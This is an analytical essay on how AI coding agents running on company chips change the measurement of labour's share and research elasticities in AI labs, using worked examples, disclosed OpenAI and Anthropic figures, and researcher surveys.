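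## How does the inference change when AI systems do part of the research?

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. An AI company can now get more research labour without hiring anyone by running these agents on some of its chips, so wages no longer measure everything it spends on labour. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a tenth of its researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day.

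A junior research scientist on $350,000 a year earns about $960 per calendar day. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost two and a half times that. But list prices include a profit, so the agents cost OpenAI less. If it takes in $7 for every dollar it spends running its chips, as Anthropic did when serving customers in the first half of 2026, the agents cost it only about $340 a day.

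The right price depends on what else OpenAI could do with the chips. Running agents for its own staff costs it close to the list price in lost sales if it is turning customers away, but close to zero if the chips would otherwise sit idle.

### People, experiments and agents

To count this labour properly, we have to split research spending between people, experiments and agents. The imaginary lab spends $300 million on salaries and has 10,000 chips that cost $20,000 each. If 9,000 chips run experiments and 1,000 run agents, people account for 60% of the lab's research spending, experiments for 36% and agents for 4%. Human and AI labour together therefore make up 64%.

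A year later, half the chips run AI agents. Labour's share, including the agents' work, is now 80%, but an outsider who sees only the wage bill and the chip bill would still estimate it at 60%.

The same problem affects Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, in which labour's share was 34% and compute's was 66%. If agents used 5% of that compute, labour's true share was 37%. If they used half, it was 67%. With ρ at −0.4, and people and agents counted as one input, the ceiling on research speed would be about 3 times the present pace if agents used 5% of the compute and 16 times if they used half.

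Agents also complicate forecasts in which labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. Agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so adding AI labour leaves less compute for experiments. This effect shrinks as agents need less compute. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs OpenAI's models, which helped to cut serving costs by 20%. If the same saving applied to agents inside the company, the same chips could run 25% more of them.

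### A chip can do either job

The way a company divides its chips between agents and experiments shows how it values labour relative to experimental compute. Let G be the number of chips that run agents, E the number that run experiments, and Y the pace of progress.

1. If a chip would add more progress by running agents, the company should move it there from experiments, and vice versa. It should stop when the two marginal products are equal, so MP_G = MP_E.
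2. The output elasticities are ε_G = MP_G × G / Y and ε_E = MP_E × E / Y.
3. Dividing one by the other gives ε_G / ε_E = G / E.

When the imaginary lab uses 1,000 chips for agents and 9,000 for experiments, it makes 50 improvements a year, of which the last chip in each use adds 0.002. The elasticities are therefore 0.04 for agents and 0.36 for experiments, the same one-to-nine ratio as the chips.

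Now suppose the agents improve, so that another chip running them would add 0.005 improvements a year. Moving 100 chips from experiments to agents would then add about 0.3 improvements a year, as much as hiring another researcher, at no extra cost. The gain from each chip shrinks as the lab moves more of them. If the lab stops when each use has 5,000 chips, the two elasticities are equal.

This calculation uses neither salaries nor chip prices, so unrecorded share awards don't affect it. Old contracts, bulk discounts and chip shortages don't affect it either, because they change the cost of a chip equally in both uses. The company can also move chips between the two uses much faster than it can recruit people.

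A company's decision to move chips from experiments to AI agents also comes close to the evidence missing from Davidson's argument. A company that hires a researcher may be planning to buy chips for her, so her salary doesn't show what she would add without them. But a company that moves a chip from experiments to agents gets more labour and fewer experiments. If its managers do this deliberately, they must think the extra labour is worth the lost experiments, which they wouldn't if compute for experiments were a hard bottleneck.

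The test has weaknesses of its own. If each chip's worth of agents needs exactly nine chips' worth of experiments, the company will split its chips one to nine even though more of either alone would add nothing. Some chips suit one use better than the other. Researchers who get agents free may run them until the last one adds little, just as they ask for more GPUs when those are free. The company also has to sort its computing into the two categories, which is harder when agents start experiments themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments to improve a small model that helps it generate text faster. The chips that ran those experiments belong under E, and the chips that ran Sol while it planned the experiments belong under G.

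### What the companies have disclosed

Nobody outside the companies knows G / E for any of them. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the 9 July announcement of the model. It reports that the share of research compute OpenAI devotes to "internal coding inference", which means running its models to write code for its own staff, grew 100-fold over six months.

The announcement doesn't give the share. It can't have started above 1%, or it would have ended above 100%. If it rose from 0.05% to 5%, the elasticity of agents was still only about a nineteenth that of experiments. If it rose from 0.5% to 50%, the two elasticities were equal. Cunningham and colleagues think agents' share of research spending was probably still low.

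OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. They may not measure the growth in agents' work well either, because the number of tokens agents processed inside the company grew only about 22-fold over the same six months. The token count may have grown more slowly because it seems to include teams such as sales and finance, which may already have been using agents heavily. Alternatively, researchers may have switched to larger models that need more compute per token.

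The July figure is also out of date. Emberson found that the value of the agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). With growth that fast, a company is unlikely to have settled on the best split of its chips, so the ratio in any one month may be well below its eventual level.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26% is a share of the work, which may be very different from a share of the cost or the value. If Claude leads the easiest quarter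 of the tasks, people may still supply most of what the company would pay for.

About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. That is several agents per employee, but we can't convert it into a number of chips, because an agent uses a lot of compute while it generates text and hardly any while it waits for a reply. Anthropic also gave compute percentages, but only for safety work, which used 6% of its research compute and 12% of the compute for research done by AI in a sample week in July.

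In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (March 2026) proposed that companies track the capital share of their research spending, the part spent on things like compute instead of wages. This share should rise if AI takes over work from people, but it can also rise for other reasons. If the imaginary lab bought 9,000 more chips for experiments, compute's share would go from 40% to 56% without any increase in automation. And when the lab moved 4,000 chips from experiments to agents, automation increased but the share stayed at 40%.

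Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when agents did very little research, so its capital share would be a poor measure of automation by itself. The same proposal includes a metric for how companies divide their compute among uses. If that metric separated agents from experiments, combining it with capital share would give the three-way split. Chan and colleagues suggest companies could report both metrics to governments in confidence.

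### What staff would give up for agents

OpenAI has also asked its researchers directly what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer in its November report was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The survey had 101 respondents, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

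If losing 30% of its compute would slow a team as much as losing 40% of its people, labour's elasticity is about 0.7 times that of compute. With constant returns to scale, the elasticities are 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute, and they are almost the same whether ρ is 0 or −0.4. To the nearest per cent, they equal the shares of salaries and research compute in OpenAI's reported 2024 spending.

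I suspect the match is a coincidence. The 2024 shares leave out $3 billion of training compute, much of which probably went to experiments. The survey answers are also biased, because a team that loses people but keeps its agents can give the agents some of the missing people's work. That makes headcount look less valuable than it would be otherwise. Still, the respondents use both inputs, and their answers don't suggest that either is close to worthless.

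It also suggests a fairly modest benefit from agents. A team with these elasticities would be 19% slower with 30% less compute. If a 30% cut is the most the team would accept to keep its agents, the agents make it about 23% faster. The true benefit could be larger if respondents assumed that they would still have older agents, or that they could put off some work for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer.

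More AI labour makes experiments more valuable. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If agents make labour four times as plentiful, research becomes 2.1 times as fast, and an extra chip for experiments adds 2.1 times as much progress as before. This gives a company good reason to buy more chips. If it quadruples its compute too, research becomes four times as fast.

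Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and argues that the share falls below half once we account for the extra compute. His argument also affects how we should interpret researchers' requests for chips, which should become more urgent when agents arrive because each researcher can prepare more experiments. More urgent requests would be consistent both with labour still being very useful and with experiments becoming the scarcer input.

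### Fifteen per cent per point

So far, agents have added to research by growing in number. Cunningham and colleagues use the agents' cost share to estimate the effect of more capable agents. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They model effective AI labour as C^γ × G. G is again the compute that runs agents, C is e raised to the power of the index score, and γ is the value of better agents relative to more agents. Existing estimates of γ range from about 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra point on the index is worth roughly as much as 15–30% more agents of the old quality. These estimates are based on a 2023 study of the trade-off between training a better model and running a worse one for longer, and Cunningham and colleagues consider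 them out of date.

The cost-share result implies that 1% more agents raises research effort by 1% times agents' share of research spending. A one-point improvement therefore raises effort by γ times that share. Agents end up with 20% of spending at the imaginary lab, so a one-point improvement there would add only 3–6% to research effort.

For progress to sustain its own acceleration without more chips or people, each additional point in a model's score would have to add about 15% to research effort. In their calibration, research effort has to double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, just to keep progress at the same rate. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and a 15% increase per point would nearly double effort.

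For a point to add that much, agents would have to account for half of all research spending, including salaries, if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. By April 2026, staff in an Anthropic survey reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

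The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as they acknowledge. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, criticised its sample size and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. A twofold gain would give 4.4% per point. The fourfold figure also concerns people's own tasks, whereas the threshold concerns all research effort, including experiments. If labour's elasticity is 0.5, making all labour four times as productive only doubles research effort, which again gives 4.4%.

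As another check, the formula implies that agents would need to account for between 30% and 60% of research spending for a point to add 9%. If their share was as low as Cunningham and colleagues suppose, either the 9% is too high or γ is larger than the old estimates.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose the first ten points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times. The early points would have added 4% each and the recent ones 18% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Agents can also become much more common without progress speeding up as much. In the first of its *Research acceleration* reports (September 2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use because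 research has many other potential bottlenecks.

### What researchers' pay would show

Agents are much better at some research tasks than others. OpenAI reported in November that agents completed, without help, 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that serve its models. The researchers the company interviewed credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by the summer. According to Inc. Russia, a study of Anthropic's staff found that agents spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to reply.

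Researchers' pay can stay high or even rise when they do the tasks that AI agents can't. Suppose a project takes a researcher nine hours of coding and one hour of judgement, so she finishes 200 projects a year. If agents take over the coding, she can direct 2,000. As long as the company has enough chips to run the experiments, she is worth much more to it than before. Her salary reflects how scarce her judgement is. It doesn't show that another thousand agents would be useful, since they might spend most of their time waiting for her. But it suggests that AI systems with good judgement could speed up research considerably, until the company lacked the chips to run more experiments.

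If the company has no spare chips, the same change could lower her pay. With 100 researchers and chips for only the 20,000 projects it already runs, it now needs just ten people to direct those projects, and the other 90 have little to do.

Researchers' pay could also fall while labour as a whole remained very valuable. If an agent could do a researcher's entire job with $100,000 of chips a year, no company would pay a person much more than that. Labour's elasticity could still be 0.6, in which case the company would spend 60% of its research budget on labour, but nearly all of that money would go on chips to run agents.

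An outsider who saw only the falling salaries couldn't tell these two situations apart, but seeing how the company divides its chips between agents and experiments would help. If agents are replacing people whose work is still useful, the company should be giving agents a larger share of its chips as salaries fall. If it is short of experiments, more agents won't help either, and it should be moving chips from agents to experiments.

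Average pay can also mislead because it rises when a company hires a smaller share of juniors, even if no one gets a better offer. Inc. Russia reports that junior staff fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires to 9%. If juniors cost $350,000 a year and everyone else $1 million, that change alone would raise the average cost of a new hire by 14%.
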